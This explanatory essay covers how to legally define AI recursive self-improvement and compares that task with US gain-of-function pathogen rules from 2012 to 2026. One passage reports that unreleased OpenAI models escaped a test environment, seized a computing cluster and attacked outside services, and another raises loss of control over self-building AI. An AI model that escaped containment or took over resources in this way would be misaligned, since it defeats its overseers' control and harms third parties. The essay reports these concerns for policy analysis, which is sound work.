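# How to define AI self-improvement for regulation, and what pathogen research teaches about it

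## What counts as an AI improving itself, and why must a law say?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at the same work. The idea dates from the 1960s. In 2026, leading AI companies write that they are making progress towards it, and lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento want to monitor, cap or ban it, but there is no agreed legal definition. AI already takes part in AI development in many ways, many of them as mundane as fixing a bug, so anyone writing a rule has to separate the worrying ones from the rest. US regulators have faced a similar problem since 2012 with the dangerous "enhancement" of pathogens, and have repeatedly rewritten their definition.

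### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine what it produces in response to any input. Developers arrive at these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes training as a series of stages that often overlap.

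Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. Pretraining often takes more computing power and data than any other stage, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also cites evidence that the choice of data greatly affects what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

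After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Preparing those examples has taken a lot of human labour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a broken program. A grader, which can be a person, an automatic test or another AI model, scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Developers call the tasks and their grader together an environment.

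The trained model still only turns an input into an output. To do a day's work on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, and the control code that runs the model repeatedly until a task is done. A model with a scaffold is an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, likewise counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone runs it once. The scaffold consists of ordinary text and code, which a person or the agent itself can open and change.

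AI can now contribute at four points in this process.

- The weights. A model can grade its own answers, and a training run can then use those grades to change the model's weights. Some experimental systems also adjust their weights while in use, outside any training phase.
- The data. AI models write, filter and grade training material, which makes it synthetic data. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that developers use AI judges at massive scale to filter training data. An employee of one frontier company described generating around a thousand reinforcement learning environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have built himself.
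- The scaffold. An agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and stored notes. The weights stay as they were, but the agent may perform better on its next task.
- The code for the next model. Agents write and debug the software that developers use to train a successor model, and by May 2026 most of the new code at one frontier developer came from its own models, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

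The word "self" in "self-improvement" is imprecise. An agent that edits its own scaffold is improving itself fairly literally, but a model that writes training code for a successor is improving a different model, which may not exist for months.

### From Good's machine to today's term

The mathematician Irving John Good (1965) set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which considers a machine more intelligent than any human. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine would be better at that too, and Good expected that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

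Later theorists described self-improvement more literally, as a program modifying itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a program that could modify its own architecture. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change is an improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this design requires complete self-knowledge and runs into the limits that Gödel's incompleteness theorems place on formal proof.

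A lawmaker who pictures one program editing its own source code will probably write the wrong law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, human staff, automatic graders and data centres together. On this reading, the defining feature is that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

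The companies use the term in different senses. Anthropic's June 2026 essay reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says of that stage, "we are not there yet". OpenAI saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*. By September, OpenAI was using a finer scale. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The paper set March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher and treated "full RSI" as further off.

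So a statute that used the phrase without defining it might cover nobody or cover OpenAI today, depending on whose usage a court adopted.

### Assistance, a step alone, and a closed loop

Much of the confusion goes away once one separates three things that the term covers.

AI can assist human researchers. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop, which Toner and colleagues wrote up. One highly successful researcher there said that AI models took 30 minutes to do well-chosen tasks that would have taken him hours. To some observers this looks like the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others consider it no more unusual than the move from paper to spreadsheets.

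AI can also carry out a research step alone. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

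Most people who want a law are worried about another kind of self-improvement, a loop that is both closed and compounding. A loop is closed when no human reviews the improvements before they take effect. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from loops where a person checks each change, and from loops where an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall short of a closed loop. They add that the survey may be missing the most advanced cases, because work inside the frontier companies is visible only through what the companies publish.

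A loop compounds when each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A loop can be closed without compounding, or compound without being closed. Participants at the Georgetown workshop took seriously the possibility of a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the gains are too small to feed further gains, and capabilities level off. *From AGI to ASI*, meanwhile, suggests that weak improvement loops with humans still in them are arguably running already. To apply a rule based on closure, a regulator would need to know who approved a change, which a company's records could show. A rule based on compounding would require the regulator to establish the rate of progress, which is much harder.

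### Why people want rules, and why others want the research

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automating AI research could raise the risks. People would probably understand and control the process less, because AI systems would produce more work than people could review, and competition would push companies to move fast anyway. Progress would also speed up, leaving researchers, executives and governments less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Anthropic also worries that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

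Safety work may not keep up with AI capabilities. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume progress in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would match progress in capabilities, and that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. In July, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to IFP, a US think tank. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" automated AI development.

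Researchers also have reasons to pursue RSI. OpenAI expects automated research to bring down the cost of advanced AI, and points out that an automated researcher could work on safety as well as capabilities. IFP lists faster economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and warns against slowing down lightly. Researchers also disagree about whether it is too early to worry. When the first formal workshop on RSI was being planned for a machine learning conference in April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger told the magazine Foom that the work was "unconscionable". Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could emphasise safety more clearly but said that RSI was still at an early stage.

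These hopes and fears mostly concern different activities. A coding assistant that saves an engineer an afternoon brings some of the benefit and very little of the danger, so a good rule would not restrict it.

### What a legal definition does

A statute's definitions fix who the law covers, what event triggers a duty, and what conduct a court can punish. Suppose a legislature required every frontier developer to notify a regulator before using AI for "self-improvement", and fined those that did not. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. That scope is sensible for a workshop, but as the law's trigger it would require a notice whenever an engineer used a helpful coding tool. If the law kept the same duty and fine but used Anthropic's strict meaning as the trigger, no developer would have had to give notice as of June, by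 the company's own account.

Lawyers distinguish between bright-line and risk-based definitions. A bright-line definition depends on a fact that an inspector can check without judging how dangerous the conduct is. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is one example, since a police officer can check a driver's speed with a radar gun. A risk-based definition depends on a judgement of how likely or how severe the harm is. To apply a rule such as "drive with reasonable care", a court has to consider the weather, the road, and what a careful person would have done.

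The speed limit is over-inclusive, because it catches conduct it was not meant for, such as driving at 35 on a straight, empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses conduct it was meant to prevent, such as driving at 28 past a school on black ice. The duty of care gets both cases right in principle, but drivers may not learn exactly where the line was until someone has judged them, and two courts may judge the same drive differently. Traffic law commonly uses both kinds of rule together.

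A speed limit works reasonably well because speed is easy to measure and fairly consistently related to harm. People who want to regulate AI self-improvement have not agreed on a comparable measure. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, started a project on the problem with an initial grant of $875,000, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process in which an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code so as to become "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This is a reasonable description, but a regulator using it as a legal test would have to decide how much improvement is meaningful,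 and whether a system must have improved itself or only be able to. The institute expects RSI to come through many compounding improvements, with no single breakthrough to mark its arrival. It finds broad agreement that RSI is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development.

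## How have US rules defined dangerous pathogen enhancement?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to produce human insulin. But a small part could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill a larger share of those it infects. US officials have been trying to define that part since 2012, and they and their advisers have produced seven definitions.

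All seven rules concern federal money. The US government pays for much of the country's biological research, and it has tried to control risky experiments mainly through the conditions on its grants. Laboratories that take no federal money have therefore stayed largely outside the rules.

### The ferret studies and the list of 15

In 2011 research groups led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made H5N1 bird flu more contagious. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The altered viruses could travel between ferrets through the air, as Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the results suggested, but did not prove, that H5N1 could gain the ability to cause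 a human pandemic.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had paid for both projects. In December 2011 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. It dropped the request the following March, after reading revised papers. Flu researchers meanwhile paused such work for about a year.

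The U.S. Government (2012) issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012. Its stated aim was to "preserve the benefits of life sciences research while minimizing the risk of misuse". It was also meant to collect information for an updated policy. In June 2012, Amy Patterson, an NIH official, presented the policy to university research administrators in a talk, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), using H5N1 as the case study.

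A project had to meet three conditions to qualify. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, Ebola, smallpox, anthrax and plague. It also had to fall into one of seven categories of experiment, namely those that:

- make the agent more harmful;
- disrupt immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
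- make it resist treatment or evade detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

Finally, someone had to judge whether people could "reasonably" anticipate that the research would yield knowledge or products that others could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, reproduces this test.

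The list of agents is a bright line, because an inspector can check which agents a laboratory holds. The categories are less clear-cut, because most describe a result that the experiment has not yet produced. The last condition requires a judgement about risk, and concerns deliberate misuse by others more than laboratory accidents.

The policy had few exemptions because its list of 15 agents already left out most pathogens. A laboratory that made an unlisted virus more contagious did not have to report the work. The list included no crop diseases and no coronaviruses, although the SARS coronavirus had killed several hundred people in 2003.

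According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), federal agencies reviewed the work they funded or carried out to decide which projects qualified. If a project qualified, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The policy did not ban any category of experiment outright.

A companion policy of September 2014 kept the same list and categories but made research institutions responsible for identifying the work first because, HHS explained, they "are most familiar" with the work in their own laboratories. From September 2015, a scientist working with a listed agent had to flag the project, an institutional committee had to decide whether it met the definition, and the institution then told the funding agency. The policy also covered privately funded projects with a listed agent if the institution received federal money for life sciences research.

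### The 2014 funding pause

By the time the companion policy appeared, accidents had become the more urgent concern. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives a series of biosafety incidents at government laboratories as the reason for the pause.

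On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses better able to cause disease, or to spread, in mammals via the respiratory route. (MERS, like SARS, is a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus.) The 2012 policy had covered 15 agents and seven categories of experiment, while the pause covered three kinds of virus and two effects. SARS and MERS viruses had not been on the 2012 list. The pause was also broader for influenza, since it applied to influenza viruses generally and the 2012 policy had covered only the highly pathogenic bird strains and the 1918 virus. Because the wording referred to mammals, an expected result in ferrets or mice could be enough to bring a project under the pause.

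The pause's phrase "reasonably anticipated" sets a test of foresight, which readers could easily mistake for a test of purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for members of Congress, described the pause as applying to projects in which the *intent* was to enhance the virus. A project can meet one test but not the other. Suppose a scientist wants to learn how a flu virus becomes resistant to a drug, and colleagues can foresee that the resistant viruses may also spread more easily. She does not intend that result, but the pause's wording probably covers her project.

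The pause also left open how much foresight was reasonable. Viruses mutate constantly, and at least one microbiologist complained that nobody could tell how much deliberate mutation would bring a study under the pause. According to Scientific American, the government answered that funding officers and researchers would settle this by discussing each grant. So the definition depended on negotiation in practice, even though it named specific viruses and looked clear-cut.

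Work on naturally occurring viruses was exempt, according to the trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook, but the government's text did not exempt tests likely to enhance them. Agency heads could let a project continue if they found it urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government could only encourage a voluntary pause in private work and in projects that already had federal money.

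Officials meant the pause to be temporary. A U.S. government question-and-answer sheet described it as time for a "comprehensive assessment" that would lead to a new framework for funding decisions. The pause lasted more than three years.

### Defining the result: 2016 and 2017

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity led the assessment and reported in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, which it named "gain-of-function research of concern". The board gave up naming organisms and described the pathogen that an experiment might produce. Under its definition, one had to be able to reasonably anticipate that the product would be both

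- "likely highly transmissible" and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people, and
- "likely highly virulent", meaning likely to cause significant illness or death in humans.

Because this definition requires both properties, it is much narrower than the 2012 categories. It would exclude an experiment that helped a mild cold virus spread faster, because the resulting virus would not be virulent. The 2012 policy clearly covers making anthrax resistant to an antibiotic, but this definition would not, because anthrax does not pass readily between people. But the definition is also wider than any list, because it can apply to a virus that nobody had thought of when it was written.

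The board could only advise, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance along the same lines in January 2017, and HHS turned it into a working framework that December, when NIH lifted the pause. The HHS framework called a pathogen with both properties the board had named a "potential pandemic pathogen". It counted as an *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen if it resulted from "the enhancement of the transmissibility and/or virulence of a pathogen". The starting organism could therefore be harmless, as long as the end product had both properties.

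The framework had three exemptions. It did not count pathogens as enhanced if they were circulating in nature or had been recovered from it, however dangerous they were. It also exempted pathogens that scientists modified during surveillance, which includes collecting and sequencing samples, or while developing and producing vaccines. Vaccine makers often need strains that grow unusually well, so a broad rule against enhancement could have covered routine flu vaccine production.

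These last two exemptions depend on the purpose of the work, regardless of the resulting organism's properties. The framework thus combined a risk-based trigger with nearly bright-line exemptions, so a project's description could matter as much as its danger in determining whether the framework applied.

Under the framework, the funding agency, usually NIH, first judged whether a proposal was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a review group in HHS, which weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation. The agency then decided whether to fund the proposal. The HHS group reviewed only the proposals the agency referred. The 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies also remained in force, so a flu laboratory might have to apply two definitions to one grant proposal.

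### The two categories of 2024

In May 2024, the White House tried to merge the two systems with a new policy. It replaced the 2017 framework and, according to an article posted by COGR, an association of research institutions, the dual-use policies. The new policy kept both ways of defining danger, each in its own category.

Category 1 replaced the list of 15 with a much longer one, which included every "select agent" (a pathogen or toxin whose possession federal law already regulates) and other organisms that laboratories handle under high containment. It also replaced the seven kinds of experiment with nine outcomes. Research still fell into the category only if reviewers found that someone could misuse the results to pose a significant threat.

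Category 2 of the 2024 policy replaced the 2017 framework. It did not list organisms, but covered any work that scientists could reasonably anticipate would produce a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", whatever organism they started from. The 2017 framework had required that the resulting pathogen was likely "highly virulent", whereas the 2024 policy required only that it was likely to cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality". Work could now also fall into the category by helping a pathogen evade people's existing immunity. Unaltered pathogens from nature still did not count as enhanced.

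Researchers had to identify work in either category when they proposed it, and their institution's review committee had to confirm the assessment. The funding agency then decided on Category 1 projects, while Category 2 projects also needed a review at the level of the government department. According to the COGR article, institutions were especially keen to see how NIH would apply these rules because NIH funds most of the research concerned.

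The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to revise or replace it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the policy as introduced and then "quickly rescinded", but it was not formally replaced until 2026.

### Executive Order 14292

The May 2025 order defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" in two sentences that do not quite match. The first covers research on a pathogen or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The second defines the covered activities as those that "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes and could have significant societal consequences. NIH used the first sentence in a June 2025 notice to grant holders, which *Biosafety* (2025) relayed to University of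 Maine researchers.

Those seven outcomes repeat the seven categories of 2012 in nearly the same words, with two important differences. They apply to any infectious agent or toxin, not just the 15 agents listed in 2012. The category on immunity and vaccines also no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

Some of the seven outcomes, such as helping an agent evade detection, do not necessarily make the agent more harmful or contagious. A scientist doing such work could reasonably conclude that the first sentence does not cover it but the second does.

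The order's phrase "seek or achieve" was also a change. Since 2012, each definition had depended on what scientists could reasonably anticipate. The order covers a researcher who aims at one of the outcomes or produces one by accident. It apparently doesn't cover a researcher who does neither, even if the risk was foreseeable.

The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Agency heads applied the suspension under White House guidance. The new policy was due within 120 days, by early September 2025, but the White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

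### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies had required reviews or paused funding.

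The ban covers any work on biological agents that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The drafters closed the gap in the executive order by adding the words about substantial risk. They also extended the outcome on susceptible populations to animals and plants, and included mirror organisms in a footnote. Mirror organisms are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. They fit awkwardly here because making one does not enhance an existing pathogen.

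The two remaining terms, "biological agent" and "significant negative consequences", are broad. A biological agent is any microorganism or infectious material, or a component or toxin of one, that can harm any living thing, spoil food or materials, or damage natural resources. Significant negative consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an agricultural commodity. Effects on tourism, hunting and fishing also count in combination with other harms. A plant scientist who tested whether a wheat fungus could adapt to barley might well be altering a biological agent's host range in a way that could hurt farm exports, though no previous list of 15 agents would have covered her work.

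The policy also has a less restricted category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund this work after a review confirms that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. The policy defines having "the potential" to mean that experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. In effect, an experiment is exempt if the bad outcome is highly unlikely, needs a review if the likelihood is non-trivial, and loses its funding if the risk is "substantial", a term the policy does not define.

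The exemptions are fewer and vaguer than in 2017. The policy does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products" or of countermeasures against bioterrorism, and a footnote asks reviewers to weigh such benefits against the possible harm. The policy has no exemption for surveillance. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the dangerous agent.

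The decision now passes through several hands:

1. The lead scientist determines whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, an institutional committee of at least five experts helps to analyse the risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution certifies the application as truthful, under penalty of law.
3. The funding agency checks the attestation and sends potential cases to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government.
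4. That body makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days, and the agency decides.

The review body is only partly independent. Federal funding agencies establish it, and its members are officials and outside experts who must confirm that they have no conflict of interest. It may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists attested that the rule did not apply. This addresses a weakness of the 2017 arrangement, in which reviewers saw only the proposals that an agency chose to refer.

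A scientist whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to payment, so a breach can lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. These are heavy penalties for a rule that depends on a forecast, particularly as they also apply to people who failed to notice a result.

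Privately funded work is still mostly outside the policy's scope. Institutions that receive federal money must report such work each year, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping the research nationwide would require further legislation.

The drafters describe their approach as a shift from "list-based" to "risk-based". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page summarising the policy, presents it as turning "complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". The policy does set a single standard, but it is harder to justify calling that standard clear, because two experts could easily disagree about what is substantial or significant. The American Society for Microbiology has already objected that the categories are too broad.

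The policy still uses lists in part. It bans federal funding for life sciences research in foreign countries of concern, or abroad by institutions and individuals of concern, and orders officials to publish a list of them. Agencies must assess the risk of research in other countries with weak oversight case by case.

### Have agencies issued the rules?

The new definition is of little practical use to scientists until agencies explain how they will apply it. The policy sets two deadlines for that guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 days in another. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline. CIDRAP's news report, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, gives mid-November as the expected time of implementation.

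NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by 24 November 2026. On that date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included NIH notices as recent as 16 November but still listed the July policy as a future change. Whether NIH was late depends on how the days are counted. The 120 days ended on 17 November if counted from the date on the document and on 25 November if counted from its release, while the 180 days run into January 2027. Other agencies may have acted sooner, since the Harvard list mainly follows NIH and could have missed them.

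The projects that NIH flagged under the 2025 order as potentially dangerous remain paused. Under NIH's notice, the suspension can end only once both the guidance and the new review body are in place. Agencies were supposed to set up the review body within 90 days.

Separately, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy for all research involving biohazards, with more oversight for riskier work. NIH also asks whether the existing "risk groups", which are lists of organisms sorted by how dangerous they are, remain a useful starting point when scientists genetically modify those organisms. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet finalized the policy.

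### From lists to judgement

| Year and rule | Trigger | List or open-ended | Exemptions | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy, with 2014 companion | One of seven kinds of experiment on a listed agent, with results open to direct misuse | List of 15 agents and toxins | Anything off the list; some work on immunity and vaccines with a clinical or agricultural justification | Federal agencies; from 2015, institutions first |
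| 2014 funding pause | Reasonably anticipated increase in disease or respiratory spread in mammals | List: influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Most work on natural viruses; urgent public health or security needs | Funding officers, in discussion with researchers |
| 2016 advisory board | Reasonably anticipated product that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | Open-ended | Surveillance; vaccine work; study of circulating pathogens | Advice only; the board proposed review by agencies and departments |
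| 2017 HHS framework | Reasonably anticipated creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Open-ended | Natural pathogens; surveillance; vaccine work | Funding agency, after advice from an HHS group on cases it refers |
| 2024 policy | Category 1: nine outcomes with listed agents. Category 2: a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Both: a long list for Category 1, open-ended for Category 2 | Unaltered natural pathogens do not count as enhanced | Researcher, institution and agency; department review for Category 2 |
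| 2025 Executive Order 14292 | Research that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could have significant societal consequences | Open-ended | None in the definition | Agency heads, under White House guidance |
| 2026 policy | As in 2025, plus research with a substantial risk of an outcome | Open-ended for organisms; list for foreign entities | Purely computational work; essential medical products | Researcher, institution and agency, after advice from a single review body |

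A list of agents limits how many people have to think about the rule. In 2013 a biologist who worked with none of the 15 listed agents could ignore the dual-use policy. In 2026 every life scientist who applies for a federal grant has to attest in writing that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the project doesn't involve pathogens.

Officials changed the list of organisms far more than they changed their idea of a dangerous result. The seven outcomes of 2026 closely resemble those of 2012, and the 2024 policy contained versions of most of them. Officials also kept revising how likely and how severe a result had to be for the rules to cover it, and whose opinion counted.

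None of the seven definitions is purely a bright-line rule. A funding agency has to decide before the experiment, when it can establish which organism a lab has but can only predict what the work will produce. The 2012 and 2014 lists reduced the number of predictions required but did not make those predictions easier.

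## Why did the pathogen definitions keep failing?

The definitions in the US rules on pathogens let risky experiments through without review and also stopped safe ones. The documented cases point to six weaknesses, and most of the rules had several of them. Much of the evidence comes from a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and from a 2022 experiment at Boston University that combined two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19.

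### Predicting what an experiment will produce

Under the 2017 framework, funding agencies referred a proposal to the review group at HHS only if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the framework set no standard for this phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean a dangerous pathogen was more likely than not to result, but that other people might take it to mean the result was certain. On either reading, an experiment with a 20% chance of creating a pandemic virus would have needed no extra review.

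Officials disagreed about whether this mattered. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, had written its own guidance advising staff to err on the side of inclusion.

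The review group saw very few projects. GAO counted three by September 2022, all on influenza and all from NIAID. ASPR's *Research Reviews* puts the final total at four. Two of those had first received funding in 2013 and were already subject to the 2014 pause, so the group saw only two others in more than seven years under the framework. It found the riskiest parts of those two unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund those parts.

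Four may not be too few. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list, but many of these may have carried little pandemic risk. HHS published little about its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rest were harmless or whether staff read "reasonably anticipated" narrowly. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for the phrase, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

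A written standard would help only up to a point. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, raised a more basic problem in a *Science* news report, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). She said researchers do experiments precisely because they cannot always predict the results.

### Enhanced compared with what?

The Boston University team wanted to know why the Omicron variant caused milder disease than earlier strains. They took a strain from the start of the pandemic and gave it Omicron's spike, the protein that lets the virus into cells. Then they infected mice engineered to be susceptible to the virus. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that eight of the ten mice exposed to the hybrid died or had to be killed, while the early strain killed all six mice that received it.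 Omicron itself killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022), who study biosafety policy.

Fox News reported that Boston University claimed to have made a "more lethal" strain. The university replied that the hybrid was "less dangerous" than the original virus, according to CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*. Both sides could cite the mouse data, because the hybrid was deadlier than one of its two parent strains and less deadly than the other. The 2017 framework's definition of enhancement didn't specify which strain to compare a new one with. The statistical evidence for the university's "less dangerous" claim was also fairly weak, since it rested on two surviving mice.

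Agreeing on one parent strain as the baseline would not have ended the argument. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, pointed out that the hybrid could evade many antibodies, as Omicron did, and was more able to cause disease than the Omicron then in circulation. So even if the hybrid was slightly less lethal than the early strain, it might have been better at infecting people who were already immune.

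The evolutionary virologist Jesse Bloom considered the experiment relatively low-risk for a different reason. Newer variants had already outcompeted both parent strains, so the hybrid would probably not have spread widely if it had escaped. On that view, the hybrid should be compared with the variants circulating at the time, which change every few months. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the experiments were "unquestionably" gain-of-function research, but that the term covers many harmless experiments as well as some potentially dangerous ones.

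### Two sides, two definitions

In May and July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then the director of NIAID, argued at Senate hearings about whether the US had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Nobody disputed that US money had gone to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received nearly $600,000 from an NIH grant to EcoHealth, according to *Fauci and Paul, Round 2* (2021), an article by the fact-checking project FactCheck.org. The July exchange concerned a 2017 paper in which researchers put the spike proteins of two newly discovered bat coronaviruses into a third. Both hybrids could infect and multiply in human cells in the laboratory.

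Paul used "gain-of-function" in something like its everyday sense and said that these were animal viruses that had become more transmissible in humans. He also cited Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University. Reason's *Is Anthony Fauci Lying About NIH Funding of Wuhan Lab Research?* quotes Ebright as saying that the work "epitomizes" the definition in the 2014 funding pause. Fauci answered that qualified staff "up and down the chain" had judged that the research was not gain-of-function. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, had said in May that the agency never approved gain-of-function research on coronaviruses that would have made them more transmissible or lethal for *humans*. The pause had referred to *mammals*, so an experiment that made a virus more dangerous to mice might meet the definition Ebright used but not the one Collins used.

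The science did not settle the dispute either. Stanley Perlman, a coronavirus researcher at the University of Iowa, told FactCheck.org that viruses in this type of research are almost always weakened, and that growth in a dish doesn't show that a virus infects people more easily. Several experts agreed with Fauci's description of the experiment, according to Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* (2021).

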